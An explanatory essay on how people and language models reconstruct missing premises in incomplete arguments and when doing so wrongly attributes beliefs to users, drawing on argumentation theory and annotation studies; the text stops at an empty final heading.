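# How language models fill in unstated premises and attribute beliefs to users

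## Incomplete arguments and the beliefs behind them

An enthymeme is an argument that leaves at least one premise, or its conclusion, unstated. Enthymemes are very common in everyday speech and writing. To answer one, a person or a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) has to supply some of what is missing. A model may then treat the claim it supplied as something the user believes.

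Suppose a user writes to a chatbot, "The city should close the main street to cars. Children cross it on their way to school." The second sentence is the reason for the first, but it does not lead to that conclusion by itself. An interpreter has to add a claim that connects them, perhaps that the traffic endangers the children or that their safety matters more than drivers' convenience. Such an added claim is called a missing premise.

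Many unstated assumptions are not missing premises. Burke (1985), in *Unstated Premises*, uses the philosopher Robert Ennis's terms "back-up" for an assumption that supports a stated premise and "gap-filler" for one that links the stated premises to the conclusion. Suppose someone argues that the city should close a street because its traffic endangers children. The assumption that the school is across the street from where the children live is a back-up, while the assumption that a city should close streets where traffic endangers children is a gap-filler. Only gap-fillers are missing premises. *The Problem of Missing Premises*, a chapter on the analysis of arguments, gives a reason for this restriction. Every argument assumes that its words have meanings and that its subject exists. If such assumptions counted as missing premises, nobody could ever complete even the shortest and clearest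 argument.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric*, Aristotle's predecessors used the word "enthymeme" for clever sayings and short paradoxical arguments, and he redefined it as the form that proof takes in public speech. A long tradition understood him to mean a truncated syllogism, a formal deduction with one proposition left out. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, recount that the scholar Myles Burnyeat questioned this reading in 1994. He suggested that early commentators may have altered the passage that calls the enthymeme incomplete, and that Aristotle's own idea was probably closer to argument fitted to an audience.

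### Why people leave premises out

The oldest explanation is that the hearer already knows the premise. In *Rhetoric*, Aristotle gives the example of a speaker who wants to show that Dorieus won a contest with a crown for its prize. The speaker need only say that Dorieus won at the Olympic games, because everybody knows that the Olympic prize is a crown and "the hearer adds it himself".

The philosopher Paul Grice later turned this habit into a rule of cooperative conversation, the maxim of quantity. The course handout *Grice's System* divides the maxim into two parts: be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more informative than that. The second part explains why people leave obvious premises unstated. *Finding enthymemes in real-world texts*, a study of whether two annotators can agree on what an argument leaves out, points out that a listener would find it trivial and unnatural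 to hear a widely accepted fact stated explicitly. Someone writing about the main street, for example, does not need to add that a moving car can injure a child.

People also leave premises unstated for less cooperative reasons. According to the same study, speakers prefer not to state reasons that may be weak, and every extra claim gives the listener something else to disagree with. Pastor and Oostdijk describe an analysis of Italian campaign slogans from 2006 in which voters did not challenge contestable claims that the slogans only implied, but immediately resisted the same claims and found them implausible when pilot versions stated them outright. One proposed explanation is that readers who work out an unstated message take it for their own thought and believe it more readily. In the main street argument, the contestable claim is that closing the street is a better remedy than, for example,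 a crossing guard. A reader who is thinking about children and cars may agree to the closure without noticing that claim.

And sometimes the speaker has not noticed it either. *The Problem of Missing Premises* mentions arguers who are unaware of their own unstated assumptions.

A gap in an argument is poor evidence of what the user believes. The user may think the missing claim is too obvious to mention, may suspect it is shaky, or may never have considered it. If a model applies Grice's reading to every gap and assumes the missing claim is one both sides accept, it will present some contested claims as common ground and attribute to some users views they have never formed.

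### Four questions about one gap

"What is the missing premise?" can be a question about what the argument needs, what the speaker reasoned from, what the speaker is committed to, or what the speaker believes. These questions are easy to confuse because they have the same answer in simple cases.

Ennis distinguished needed assumptions from used assumptions. As Burke reports the distinction, needed assumptions are propositions that an argument requires if it is to be a good one, while used assumptions are the unstated reasons that the person relied on, consciously or not. Burke complained in 1985 that writers often noted this difference and then offered a single set of criteria for both, although the two call for different evidence. An analyst finds a needed assumption by comparing the argument with some standard of good support. A used assumption is a hypothesis about a person, so the analyst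 asks which assumption would best explain why this speaker said these words in this setting.

The premise an argument needs can differ from what the speaker believes, even when the speaker is candid. Burke discusses an old example about a red-headed woman's bad temper. The argument needs only the claim that red-headed women are bad-tempered, but someone who argues this way more plausibly believes it of red-headed people in general. The narrower claim is safer, since it cannot be false unless the broader one is too, but that is no evidence of which claim the speaker had in mind. Burke therefore distinguishes the plausibility of an assumption from the plausibility that somebody made it. Likewise, the main street argument needs only some claim about this street and these children, but the user may have started from a sweeping view about cars in town centres.

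A commitment is a claim that others can fairly hold a speaker to because of what the speaker said, whether or not the speaker privately believes it. The idea comes largely from the logician Charles Hamblin, who in 1970 described each party to a discussion as keeping a store of the statements they have publicly accepted. *A dialogue model of belief* quotes his remark that this store "need not correspond with his real beliefs".

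*The Problem of Missing Premises* argues that people are committed to what their beliefs entail, meaning whatever cannot be false if those beliefs are true, but not to every claim that would entail their beliefs. An unstated conclusion is therefore fairly safe to fill in. If an advertiser says that bigger burgers are better and that Burger King's are bigger, a reader may hold the advertiser to the conclusion that Burger King's are better. Filling in an unstated premise is less safe. "The city should close every street that children cross on their way to school" would, together with the user's stated reason, entail the user's conclusion, but the user isn't committed to it. The user has claimed only that the conclusion is true, that the reason is true, and that the reason supports the conclusion, and several much weaker premises would also connect the two.

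Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, divides a speaker's commitments into a "light side", which is explicit, and a "dark side", which others must infer from what the speaker says and does. His example is the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that proposed a large expansion of national health care. Critics inferred from its conservatism that it must be committed to opposing government bureaucracy where private services would do, and accused it of inconsistency. Its defenders replied that their conservatism had room for compassion. Walton thinks the critics had enough grounds to demand an answer. But they had inferred a particular view from a general label, and the reply shows how such an inference can be wrong. The remedy he describes is to ask the other party whether they are committed to the claim.

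Belief is the most private of the four. *A dialogue model of belief* borrows the case of a small investor who is convinced, deep down, that only the stockbroker ever gets rich, but out of greed still accepts the broker's forecast of enormous gains. The investor accepts and acts on the opposite of what they believe. The same paper describes a practical version of the problem in software. Designers of communicating programs tried a rule under which one program may tell another something only if the first believes it and can establish that the second does not. A programmer may have no way to determine either, so many researchers switched to tracking commitments, which leave a public record.

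In the main street example, the four questions can all have different answers. Suppose the user owns a café there, wants to put tables outside, and mentions the schoolchildren because the council will listen to that. The argument needs a premise about danger, roughly that the traffic puts the children at enough risk to justify closing the street, but the owner reasoned from a premise about trade. By offering the argument, the owner commits to the claim that the children's crossing is a good reason for closure, and a councillor could fairly bring this up later. The owner may still privately believe that drivers on the street are careful and the children are safe. A parent who saw a near miss could write the same two sentences, and for the parent the premise about danger might be the right answer to all four questions.

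### Attribution, stated and silent

Attribution means treating a claim as something the user believes or values, either by saying so or by answering as if it were so. Some attribution is part of understanding anyone. Oswald (2016), in *Commitment Attribution and the Reconstruction of Arguments*, argues that a hearer who takes an utterance to mean something thereby takes the speaker to be committed to it. A hearer who gets the meaning wrong therefore attributes commitments the speaker never made. If the hearer then attacks those commitments, the result is a straw man, a version of the position that is easier to attack than the one the speaker holds. Oswald sets aside the speaker's sincerity as a separate question, so his account covers what the speaker communicated but not what the speaker believes.

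An attribution can therefore fail in two ways. It is unsupported if the user's words do not justify it, whether or not it is true, and it is false if the user does not hold the belief or value attributed to them.

A model might answer the parent with "You believe that cars have no place in town centres." Two sentences about one street do not justify this attribution, though it may still be true if, for example, the parent has campaigned for car-free centres for years. The model would then be right by luck, since it would have made the same guess about anyone who wrote those two sentences. A reasonable reading of a user's words can also be false, as it would be if the model told the café owner, "You think the traffic is putting these children at risk."

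The two failures also require different evidence. Anyone who can read the conversation can judge roughly whether the user's words support an attribution, though support comes in degrees and readers will disagree about borderline cases. Finding out whether the attribution is true requires asking the user or learning about them in another way. The number of unsupported attributions could therefore be higher or lower than the number of false ones.

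It also matters whether a model states its guess about a user's beliefs or builds it into the answer. If the model writes "you believe X", the user can see the guess and object. But a model asked to help with the main street argument might draft a plan that bans all vehicles, including buses and residents' cars, assuming that this is what the user wants. Because the plan doesn't mention the user's beliefs, the assumption shows only in what the plan includes and leaves out. A user who had never thought about buses might not notice that the model had made that choice for them.

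"Your argument assumes X" is literally a claim about what the argument requires, which is the first of the four questions, and not about what anyone believes. But a user can easily hear it as "you assume X", and a model can shift from the first claim to the second in its next sentence.

### From gap to answer

The path from an incomplete argument to a reply has five steps, though a model doesn't have to perform them in order or as separate operations. A reply can go wrong at any of them, and a mistake at one does not imply a mistake at the others.

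1. Finding the gap. The model treats the two sentences as an argument and registers that the children's crossing does not by itself establish that the city should close the street. A model could also miss the gap, or see one where the user was only describing the street.
2. Generating candidates. Several claims would connect the reason to the conclusion, some about danger on this street and others about what cities owe to children anywhere.
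3. Choosing one. The model settles on a candidate because it makes the argument strong, or because it seems closest to what the user meant, or because it adds the least.
4. Attributing it. The chosen claim stops being a proposal about the argument and becomes a view of the user's. Argumentation theorists have a safeguard here that is easy to skip. In a procedure that Oswald takes from Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, the analyst first lists the premises that would complete the argument, then checks which of them belong to the speaker's commitments in that context, and only then picks the most informative of those that remain. A model that picks the best premise first and assigns it to the user afterwards has left out the check.
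5. Acting on it. The model advises, objects, praises or drafts on the footing that the user holds the claim. Oswald observes that people in conversation can ask for more information when they are unsure what a speaker meant, while an analyst working from a text usually cannot. A chatbot is in the first position, so it can still put the question to the user before it acts.

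## Why many different premises fit the same gap

One way for a model to fill a gap in an argument is to follow deductivism, the view that every good argument is deductively valid, meaning that its conclusion cannot be false if its premises are true. A deductivist adds premises until the argument is valid and then asks whether those premises are true. *The Problem of Missing Premises*, by the philosopher Trudy Govier, opposes this method but grants that it has great intuitive appeal. Govier finds the method even in a logic textbook by Stephen Thomas, whose broader theory of argument conflicts with it.

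Deductivists would have to add premises to nearly every argument people make. David Hitchcock's chapter *The Problem of Missing Premisses* reports on samples of arguments from scholarly books and from calls to radio talk shows. The conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in 6% of the scholarly arguments and 7.7% of the spoken ones.

### Validity and the associated conditional

P stands for the stated premises taken together, C for the conclusion, and X for whatever the interpreter adds. The completed argument is valid if P and X cannot both be true while C is false. One X that always makes it valid is "if P then C", called the argument's associated conditional, because anyone who accepts both it and P has to accept C. Hitchcock (1985), in *Enthymematic Arguments*, shows that even an argument from "two plus two equals four" to the name of the Mongolian capital becomes valid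 this way.

Any claim that entails the associated conditional works too, because the interpreter can derive the conditional from it and then use the conditional and P to derive C. No other claim works. If X does not entail "if P then C", there is a possible situation in which X is true and the conditional is false. Logicians count this kind of conditional as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. In that situation, then, P and X are true and C is false, so the completed argument is invalid. With ⊨ for "entails" and → for "if … then", the result is:

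P, X ⊨ C if and only if X ⊨ (P → C)

Infinitely many premises can make an incomplete argument valid. The conclusion itself does, although adding it makes the argument circular. If some premise X works, so does "X and Y" for any Y. Checking for validity is therefore not enough to identify the premise the speaker had in mind.

The user wrote that the city should close the main street to cars because children cross it on their way to school. A model might add any of these four claims.

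| Added premise | Valid with the stated reason alone? | What it attributes to the user |
|---|---|---|
| If children cross the main street on their way to school, the city should close it to cars. | Yes | Only the step the user has already taken from reason to conclusion |
| Traffic on the main street endangers anyone who crosses it on foot. | No | A factual belief about one street |
| The city should close to cars every street that children cross on their way to school. | Yes | A policy for many streets, including some the user has never thought about |
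| Cars do not belong in cities. | No | A view about city life in general |

The premise about danger doesn't fill the gap by itself. A person could accept it, agree that children cross the street, and still prefer a crossing guard to a closure. The argument also needs a premise such as "The city should close any street whose traffic endangers children", which is a policy the user never stated. A weaker version might cover only dangers that less drastic measures wouldn't remove, but then the model would also have to add that no such measure would work on this street.

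The rule about school routes is sufficient by itself, but only in that wording. If the model wrote "every street near a school" instead, it would also have to add the premise that the main street is near a school. The user didn't say that, and the children may cross the main street a mile from their school.

The claim about cars in cities also needs the premises that the main street is in a city, which nobody would dispute, and that a city should close its streets to whatever does not belong there. The conclusion then follows without any mention of children. As Hitchcock notes, a valid argument with a redundant premise is still valid. But the redundancy counts against the claim as an interpretation, because a user who started from that view would have had less reason to bring up the walk to school.

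The rule about school routes entails the associated conditional but does not follow from it. A user could accept the conditional but drop the rule when someone mentions the road to the hospital. If a model picks the rule because it makes the argument valid, it attributes to the user a policy that the argument does not need, since the conditional would also make it valid.

### Govier's case against deductivism

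Govier first objects that under deductivism no argument contains a bad inference, because the analyst adds premises until every argument is valid. A hasty generalisation or a weak analogy becomes a valid argument with a false premise. She thinks this conflicts with long traditions in logic, which recognise both fallacies and good arguments, such as inductive ones, whose premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it.

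The critic then has to decide which added premises to check. Thomas's textbook counts an argument as unsound only if every possible set of completing premises contains a falsehood. There is no end to such sets, so nobody could confirm that an argument is unsound. Thomas tells readers to settle in practice for trying every reasonable way to complete the argument, which Govier finds unsatisfactory in practice and in theory.

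Her main example comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who wrote about population control in 1970. Hardin asked readers to imagine sterilising a woman at the birth of her twentieth child. Since this idea is not shocking, he reasoned, the number could come down until it was low enough to control the population. Govier considers this a plain mistake, because the two cases differ enormously in moral terms. A deductivist, however, has to complete the argument first, and she considers three ways to do it:

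1. If sterilisation is permissible after a twentieth child, it is permissible at whatever point population control requires.
2. An operation that is permissible in an extreme case is also permissible in a less extreme case that matters to society.
3. Anything at all that is permissible in an extreme case is also permissible in a less extreme case that matters to society.

The conditional about the twentieth child is the associated conditional. It is redundant because deciding whether it is true is the same task as deciding whether Hardin's conclusion follows from his premise. The broader principles about operations and about actions in general give a critic something new to examine, but only because they cover cases Hardin never mentioned. They are also much easier to attack than what he wrote, so it may be unfair to hold him to them. Govier concludes that the generality that makes such a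 premise useful to a critic also makes it doubtful as an interpretation.

A model that answers the main street user faces the same dilemma. It can reply, "You are assuming that if children cross this street, the city should close it", which adds nothing to what the user said. Or it can reply, "You are assuming that the city should close every street children cross", and then object that this would shut half the roads in town. That is a good objection to the rule, but the user may never have held such a rule.

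An analyst might instead look for premises that are neither the associated conditional nor a generalisation of it. Govier tries this on a passage by Stephen Toulmin and June Goodfield about Voltaire's attempts to weigh fire. Toulmin and Goodfield argue that common sense in Voltaire's day differed from ours because the chemist Lavoisier helped to create ours, and that we should therefore distrust our feeling that fire is obviously not a substance. Govier adds the premises that Lavoisier had not yet done his work in Voltaire's time, that what seems obvious depends on common sense, and that changeable common sense deserves suspicion. The argument is still invalid. After adding two more premises, she is not sure that even its first step is valid, and she doubts that the original contained so many premises.

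Deductivists argue that anyone who sincerely argues for a conclusion believes it, and that anyone who believes a conclusion must also believe some set of claims that entails it. They conclude that an analyst who adds enough premises to entail the conclusion adds only what the speaker already accepts. Govier rejects the second claim. As a claim about psychology, it is false, because people believe things on partial evidence, bad evidence or none. As a claim about what people are logically committed to, it requires every belief to rest on others that guarantee it, which she regards as an extreme and implausible theory of knowledge. Even if the claim were true, indefinitely many sets of premises would entail the conclusion, and the analyst's set would probably not be the speaker's. So even proof that the main street user believed some sufficient premise would not show that the user believed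 the rule about school routes.

### Hitchcock's defence of the general premise

Hitchcock agrees that adding the associated conditional does not help a critic, but he thinks the general premise is legitimate. One of his examples is the argument that Depo-Provera, a contraceptive injection, is safe because it is an effective contraceptive. The associated conditional is "if Depo-Provera is an effective contraceptive, then it is safe." If the drug is safe, this conditional is true, since a conditional of this kind is false only when its second part is false. But the argument is bad, because effectiveness does not show safety. A critic might answer that the same reasoning would make the Dalkon Shield safe, though this intrauterine device prevented pregnancy but harmed its users. This answer is relevant only if the argument depends on a general premise, roughly that effective contraceptives are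 safe.

He therefore proposes that the analyst write out the associated conditional, find the expressions that occur in it more than once, and generalise over them as widely as context and plausibility allow. In the main street argument, the repeated expression is the street, so the procedure produces the rule about school routes. *The Case of the Missing Premise* says that such generalising is appealing because it is mechanical. For an argument from a suspect's confession to the suspect's guilt, the paper gives the result as "Anyone who confesses to a crime is guilty."

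The procedure leaves some choices to the analyst. Hitchcock considers the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is already legal. "Marijuana", "alcohol" and "legal" all occur twice. If the analyst generalises only over "marijuana", the premise concerns things no more dangerous than alcohol. A critic then could not object that the same reasoning would have justified legalising heroin in the nineteenth century, when opium was legal. If the analyst generalises over "legal" as well, the premise becomes absurd, since one substance cannot take on every property of another. The analyst also has to decide how wide a class to cover. A rule about all activities would invite comparisons between driving without a seat belt and hang-gliding, so in his later chapter Hitchcock limits the rule to recreational drugs.

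He makes these choices by judging what is plausible and what the context allows, and both judgments depend on the interpreter. In the main street example, the user's two sentences do not settle whether the rule covers motorways, bus routes, or only streets with an easy detour, so a model would have to decide.

Hitchcock suggested in conference papers from 1983, early versions of parts of the 1985 article, that an analyst can aim for validity as a working method without holding that all good arguments are valid. Govier replied by asking what the point of the method would then be. She argues that if the original argument was never meant to be deductive, a false premise that an analyst added to make it deductive shows nothing about the original. She also objects that a generalisation always goes beyond what the author said, so it is always open to question whether the author is committed to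 it.

Distinguishing Ennis's needed assumptions from his used assumptions resolves part of this disagreement. Hitchcock calls them the "argument's assumption" and the "arguer's assumption", and says that evaluation requires the first. The reply about the Dalkon Shield is a fair test of an inference, whoever made it. But Hitchcock also holds that an arguer implicitly commits to the argument's assumption in drawing the conclusion. That seems right for someone who argues that Socrates is mortal because he is a man. It seems too strong, and Govier's view more convincing, for the main street user, who may think the children's crossing is a good reason to close this street because, for example, an empty road runs parallel to it.

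### What the argument needs and what the arguer used

Ennis recognised that, besides back-ups and gap-fillers, an argument can need presuppositions, without which a statement would be neither true nor false. Chittleborough (1999) reports his example in *Psychological Perspectives on the Perception, Appraisal, and Production of Everyday Arguments*. The statement that the missile gap will take five years to eliminate presupposes that there is a missile gap. Similarly, a proposal to close the main street to cars presupposes that cars can use it now. If they can't, there is no traffic to stop, and no gap-filler can fix the proposal.

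The premise an arguer had in mind may not make the argument valid. Hitchcock discusses the argument "All socialists support trade unions, so you are a socialist." The speaker was presumably thinking that the listener supports trade unions. Adding this premise leaves the argument invalid, since many people who are not socialists also support unions. To make it valid, an analyst has to add something like "You have every property whose possessors all support trade unions", which hardly anyone would have in mind. A model that searched only for premises that make the argument valid would therefore discard the most likely one and keep an unlikely one.

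Chittleborough had ten first-year psychology students at the University of Adelaide each write arguments on illegal graffiti, on who should pay for the university's child care centre, and on what the penal system owes to victims. Other participants, most of them graduates, listed the assumptions behind these arguments. Chittleborough then interviewed five of the writers and asked whether they had "operated under" each assumption on the list.

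The readers had listed 68 assumptions for these five writers. Chittleborough discarded 31, mostly because the writer had stated the claim outright. The writers denied having made 17 (46%) of the remaining 37. They accepted the other 20, and said they had consciously thought of 13 of these while producing the argument but not the other seven. One writer, for instance, had proposed remedies for graffiti without considering that graffiti might not be a bad thing.

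These numbers come from five people looking back on their own thinking, and a writer may deny an assumption they did rely on. The readers were also looking for assumptions of every kind, not only those that fill gaps, and operating under an assumption is not quite the same as believing it. But the result shows that careful human readers can find a real assumption in an argument and the author may still disown it, and that this need not be rare.

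### Carroll's regress

Hitchcock came to doubt that a premise is missing at all, since people are often unaware of leaving anything out. He recalls reasoning that a house was just off the main road, so it would be easy to find. He was not conscious of omitting a premise, and he could not have been leaving one for an audience to supply, because he was reasoning to himself. He thinks the reasoner uses a rule to move from the reason to the conclusion, and that an analyst who writes the rule down as a premise misdescribes the reasoning.

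Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* shows why some rules have to stay out of the list of premises. The Tortoise offers Achilles a step from Euclid's geometry. The premises are that (A) things equal to the same thing are equal to each other and (B) two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The conclusion is that (Z) those two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts A and B but asks why it has to accept Z.

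Achilles answers that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise has him write this down as a new premise, C, and accepts it. But it still does not accept Z, because it has not yet agreed that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles adds that as D, and then needs E for the same reason. Months later, Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise reckons they have reached a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

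The argument from A and B to Z was valid from the start. Each new premise is the associated conditional of the argument so far, and adding it creates a longer argument with its own associated conditional. Nobody can reach a conclusion this way, so at some point a reasoner has to follow a rule without first adding it as a premise. Govier infers that analysts should never count the associated conditional as a missing premise. She cites the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's related point that people who argue from one claim to another must believe the first is a reason for the second, but that this belief need not be a suppressed premise.

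Govier applies the same lesson to arguments by analogy. One such argument compares a killer whose mind failed through mental illness with a driver whose brakes failed, and concludes that insanity is an appropriate defence to murder. James Gough and Christopher Tindale attribute to it the hidden premise that the two situations are comparable. Govier objects that this premise only describes what arguing by analogy involves. A critic has to compare the two situations with or without the extra premise.

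The regress does not rule out every added premise. "Traffic on the main street endangers anyone who crosses it on foot" is a claim about the world that someone could check against accident records. But "You assume that children crossing the street is a reason to close it" only restates the user's inference as an assumption, so a model that presents it as a hidden belief has not identified an additional belief.

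### Argumentation schemes

If rules fill part of the gap in an argument, an interpreter can start by asking what sort of rule the speaker is following. Argumentation schemes, which Walton did much to develop, are templates for common types of argument. Each comes with critical questions for testing arguments of that type. Most schemes are defeasible, meaning that they give reasonable support for a conclusion that new information can still overturn.

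The scheme for expert opinion has two premises, that a source is an expert in some subject and that the source asserts a claim in that subject. The conclusion is that the claim is plausibly true. Suppose someone argues that a bridge is unsafe because Dr Lee says so. This states the second premise, and "Dr Lee is an expert on bridges" fits as the first. A deductivist would need a much stronger premise, perhaps that whatever Dr Lee says about bridges is true. The speaker doesn't need that premise under the scheme, because the conclusion only has to be plausible. The listener can ask whether other experts agree with Dr Lee, but the speaker need not have had any view about it.

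Choosing a scheme is harder for the main street argument because several fit. As practical reasoning, which proposes a means to a goal, the argument needs the premises that the user wants the children to be safe and that closing the street would make them safer. As an argument from need for help, it needs the premises that the children need help and that the city can provide it at a reasonable cost. As an argument from consequences, it needs a prediction that the closure would do good. Reading the argument as practical reasoning attributes a goal to the user, while reading it as an argument from need for help attributes a view about what the city owes to children and can afford.

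Govier treats this classification as an act of interpretation. She observes that an analyst can easily supply the missing line of a syllogism, but only because the analyst has already decided that the passage is meant as one. People also disagree about which kinds of good argument exist, so one reader may find a gap where another finds a complete argument of a different type. A reader who takes the children's crossing as one reason for closure, to be weighed against other considerations, may see no need to add anything.

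Even after choosing a scheme, an interpreter has to decide what counts as a premise. Some textbooks omit the critical questions from the expert-opinion scheme and list more of its key assumptions as premises. The same choice arises in the main street argument, where a listener using the practical reasoning scheme can ask whether a crossing guard would protect the children just as well. If a model turns that question into a premise, it will attribute to the user the belief that nothing short of closing the street would work. If it leaves the question open, it can mention the crossing guard without attributing any view about it to the user.

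## What people write when asked for the missing premise

Infinitely many premises can fill a gap in an argument, but readers might still settle on the same one. Since 2016, several research groups have gathered evidence on this by asking people to write down the missing premise. Most of the groups were building corpora, which are collections of labelled text for training and testing software. They call the people who label the text annotators. Many of the groups use the term "warrant" for a missing premise that links a reason to a claim.

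### Free answers

Boltužić and Šnajder (2016), in *Fill the Gap! Analyzing Implicit Premises between Claims from Online Debates*, used posts from a debate website about marijuana, gay rights, abortion and Barack Obama. Other researchers had already matched the sentences in these posts to a short list of main claims on each topic. For example, a user's claim that marijuana is not taxed and that the people who sell it are usually criminals was matched to the main claim that the government can control and regulate legalised marijuana. Three hired annotators each received 500 such pairs and wrote the premises that lead from the user's claim to the main claim. They had no further instructions, but they could mark a pair as not matching, or as needing no premise because the two claims meant the same.

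For the marijuana pair, the dataset gives three premises: criminals sell whatever is not taxed, somebody should stop criminals from selling things, and the government controls and regulates whatever is taxed. The first premise implies that anyone who sells an untaxed good, such as a loaf of bread, is a criminal, although the user had written only about marijuana.

The three annotators disagreed about how many premises were missing. On average they wrote 3.6, 2.6 and 2.0 premises per gap, and they left 1.2%, 3.6% and 14.5% of the pairs unfilled because they thought the claims did not match. Their premises for the same gap shared about 32% of their words. Word overlap is a crude measure, since two people can phrase the same premise differently, and two unrelated premises about marijuana will both contain the word "marijuana". But different phrasing cannot explain why one annotator wrote nearly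 twice as many premises as another.

In one post, a user predicted six hours of empathy and joy followed by "stimulant-induced paranoia" that would surely start a third world war. The main claim was that legalising marijuana causes crime. One annotator connected the two with a single premise, that marijuana leads to irrational paranoia, which can lead to crime. Another wrote six premises, including that marijuana is a stimulant, that paranoia causes war, that war causes aggression and that aggression is a crime. The post reads like a joke, and the drug it describes does not sound much like marijuana. By adding so many premises, the second annotator attributed to the user a false belief about marijuana and a strange theory about war.

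Boltužić and Šnajder also classified 50 of the marijuana premises themselves. They labeled 85% as factual claims, 9% as value claims and 6% as policy claims. They judged that 62% were widely accepted and that only supporters of the claim would accept the other 38%. Since only 15% were about values or policy, at least 23% must have been factual claims that only one side accepts. The sample is small and covers one topic, and the two researchers often classified the same premise differently. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.42 on the type of claim and 0.53 on how widely it is accepted, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would produce. Still, if the sample is typical, a model that treats every missing premise as common ground will often be wrong.

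### Narrower tasks

Later studies gave annotators less freedom. In *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) looked for arguments that depend on a single unstated claim. They gave 5,000 reader comments from debates on the *New York Times* website to crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. The workers labelled the side each comment took, marked the reasons it gave and summarised each reason. The researchers then kept 1,955 reasons that the workers judged to favour the commenter's own side.

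Next, workers had to explain how the same reason could support the opposite claim. One commenter had argued that declawing cats should be illegal because cats need their claws for defence and instinct. The same reason could support keeping declawing legal if most house cats don't face enemies. Other workers checked that each explanation fitted the reason. A worker then changed the explanation as little as possible to make it support the original claim, which in the cat example gave "most house cats face enemies". A final round of checks removed cases where it was unclear which explanation fitted which claim, leaving 1,970 warrants.

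This method isolates one claim that a critic can test, but it works only for some arguments. For others, workers couldn't find a plausible way to turn the reason around. The method also doesn't identify what the commenter had in mind. Habernal and colleagues first suggest a different warrant for the cat argument, that declawing an animal that needs its claws for instinct would be against nature. A commenter who was thinking about nature might have no view about the enemies of house cats.

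The researchers then asked 173 people to choose between the warrant and its alternative, ten times each. They picked the intended warrant 79.8% of the time, and those with extensive training in reasoning picked it 90.9% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Familiarity with the topic made no significant difference. So people can usually tell which of two opposed statements supports a claim, but they can do this without knowing anything about the person who made it.

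Other researchers restricted the wording. Singh, Reisert and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparative Study on Collecting High-Quality Implicit Reasonings at a Large-scale*, compared free sentences with two formats in which workers had to connect key phrases from the reason and the claim, chosen either by the workers or by a program. Workers could decline if they saw no warrant to write, and after an initial filter only 231 of a possible 600 warrants remained. On a scale from 0 to 2, experts gave an average of 1.46 to the free sentences, 1.59 to warrants built on phrases the workers chose, and 1.55 to warrants built on phrases the program chose. The differences were small, but the researchers went on to collect 6,000 warrants in the format with the highest score.

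*Annotating Implicit Reasoning in Arguments with Causal Links* (Singh, Inoue and colleagues, 2021) used a stricter template. Workers had to say what an action would cause or suppress, and how that would cause or suppress the outcome in the argument. For the argument that we should ban surrogacy because it often creates abusive conditions for women, the sample answer is that a ban would reduce the number of women working as surrogates, which would reduce the abuse.

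Workers wrote 932 such explanations for 250 arguments. Other workers scored them, and 443 passed. Three experts then judged 100 of those 443 and rated only 45 as high quality. The experts' agreement with each other on quality was 0.44, so their judgments are not very reliable either. But the gap between 100 and 45 is large enough to show that the workers' approval is only weak evidence of high quality.

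Even a perfect answer in this template would supply only part of the missing premise. In the main street example, such an answer might be that closing the street would remove the cars, which would make the children's walk safer. The user's argument also depends on the claim that this safety is worth the inconvenience to drivers, which the template leaves out because it covers only causes.

### What experts add

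In *Implicit Knowledge in Argumentative Texts*, Becker, Korfhage and Frank (2019) asked two trained annotators with a background in linguistics to explain the connection between the statements in each of 719 pairs from short argumentative texts, using as few simple sentences as possible. Another expert then combined their answers into a final version.

One text contains the argument that capital punishment is not a solution because nobody can rule out judicial mistakes. The final version also includes the statements that courts decide on capital punishment and that "mistakes don't lead to solutions". The second statement covers all mistakes, but a person who opposes executions because of judicial errors more plausibly thinks that nobody can undo an execution, and may be willing to learn from other mistakes.

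This fits a wider pattern in the corpus. Becker and colleagues classified 84% of the added clauses as generic (about whole classes of things), compared with 64% of the clauses in the texts. Two annotators had only fair agreement on these classifications (0.34), and the instruction to write short, simple sentences may have encouraged generic ones. With those reservations, the experts tended to generalise much as Hitchcock's procedure does.

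### A rule for complete reconstruction

Pastor and Oostdijk compiled the most detailed recent corpus, which contains 1,482 tweets about vaccination and immigration. Five annotators and two people who checked their work spent four months on the annotation. At least three annotators read each tweet independently and decided whether it contained an enthymeme. If it did, they wrote out the argument's premises and conclusion and marked the part that the tweet left unstated.

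A reconstruction counts as complete only if it entails the conclusion. To achieve this, the annotator adds the missing premise and also writes the rule of the argumentation scheme as a conditional. With P for the stated premises and C for the conclusion as before, M for the missing premise and R for the conditional, the requirement is:

P, M, R ⊨ C

One tweet mocks the "proven" science behind the claim that the vaccine would prevent infection and transmission. It adds that Birx says it was not proven, only hoped. (Deborah Birx coordinated the White House response to Covid-19.) Pastor and Oostdijk reconstruct the argument as follows:

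- P: Birx says it was not proven that the vaccine would prevent infection and transmission.
- M: Birx is in a position to know about vaccines.
- R: If Birx is in a position to know about vaccines and says that this was not proven, then it was not proven.
- C: It was not proven that the vaccine would prevent infection and transmission.

The conclusion now follows, but only because R is the argument's associated conditional, "if P and M, then C." An annotator could replace M with any other premise, such as that Birx had no motive to play down the vaccine, and C would still follow given a matching R. Pastor and Oostdijk use entailment to ensure that no step stays hidden, and they acknowledge that a complete reconstruction can still be a misreading of the tweet.

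Annotators need other rules to narrow the choice. The argument must follow a recognisable scheme, at least two of its parts must be explicit, and the missing part must express a stance on vaccination or immigration. Annotators may add only one unstated claim, apart from any commonsense premises the argument needs.

Schemes leave some room for interpretation, even for the people who designed the rules. Their guidelines discuss a person who does not want a Covid vaccine because they want to have babies one day. The missing premise is that the vaccine causes infertility, and the guidelines class this as an argument from sign. A follow-up paper, *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026), supplies the same premise for almost the same sentence but classes the argument as one from negative consequences.

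The rules also do not determine what a tweet's author believes. Someone who thinks Birx is a fraud, and does not believe M, could still post the tweet about her because it embarrasses the officials who had called the science proven.

### What the agreement figures measure

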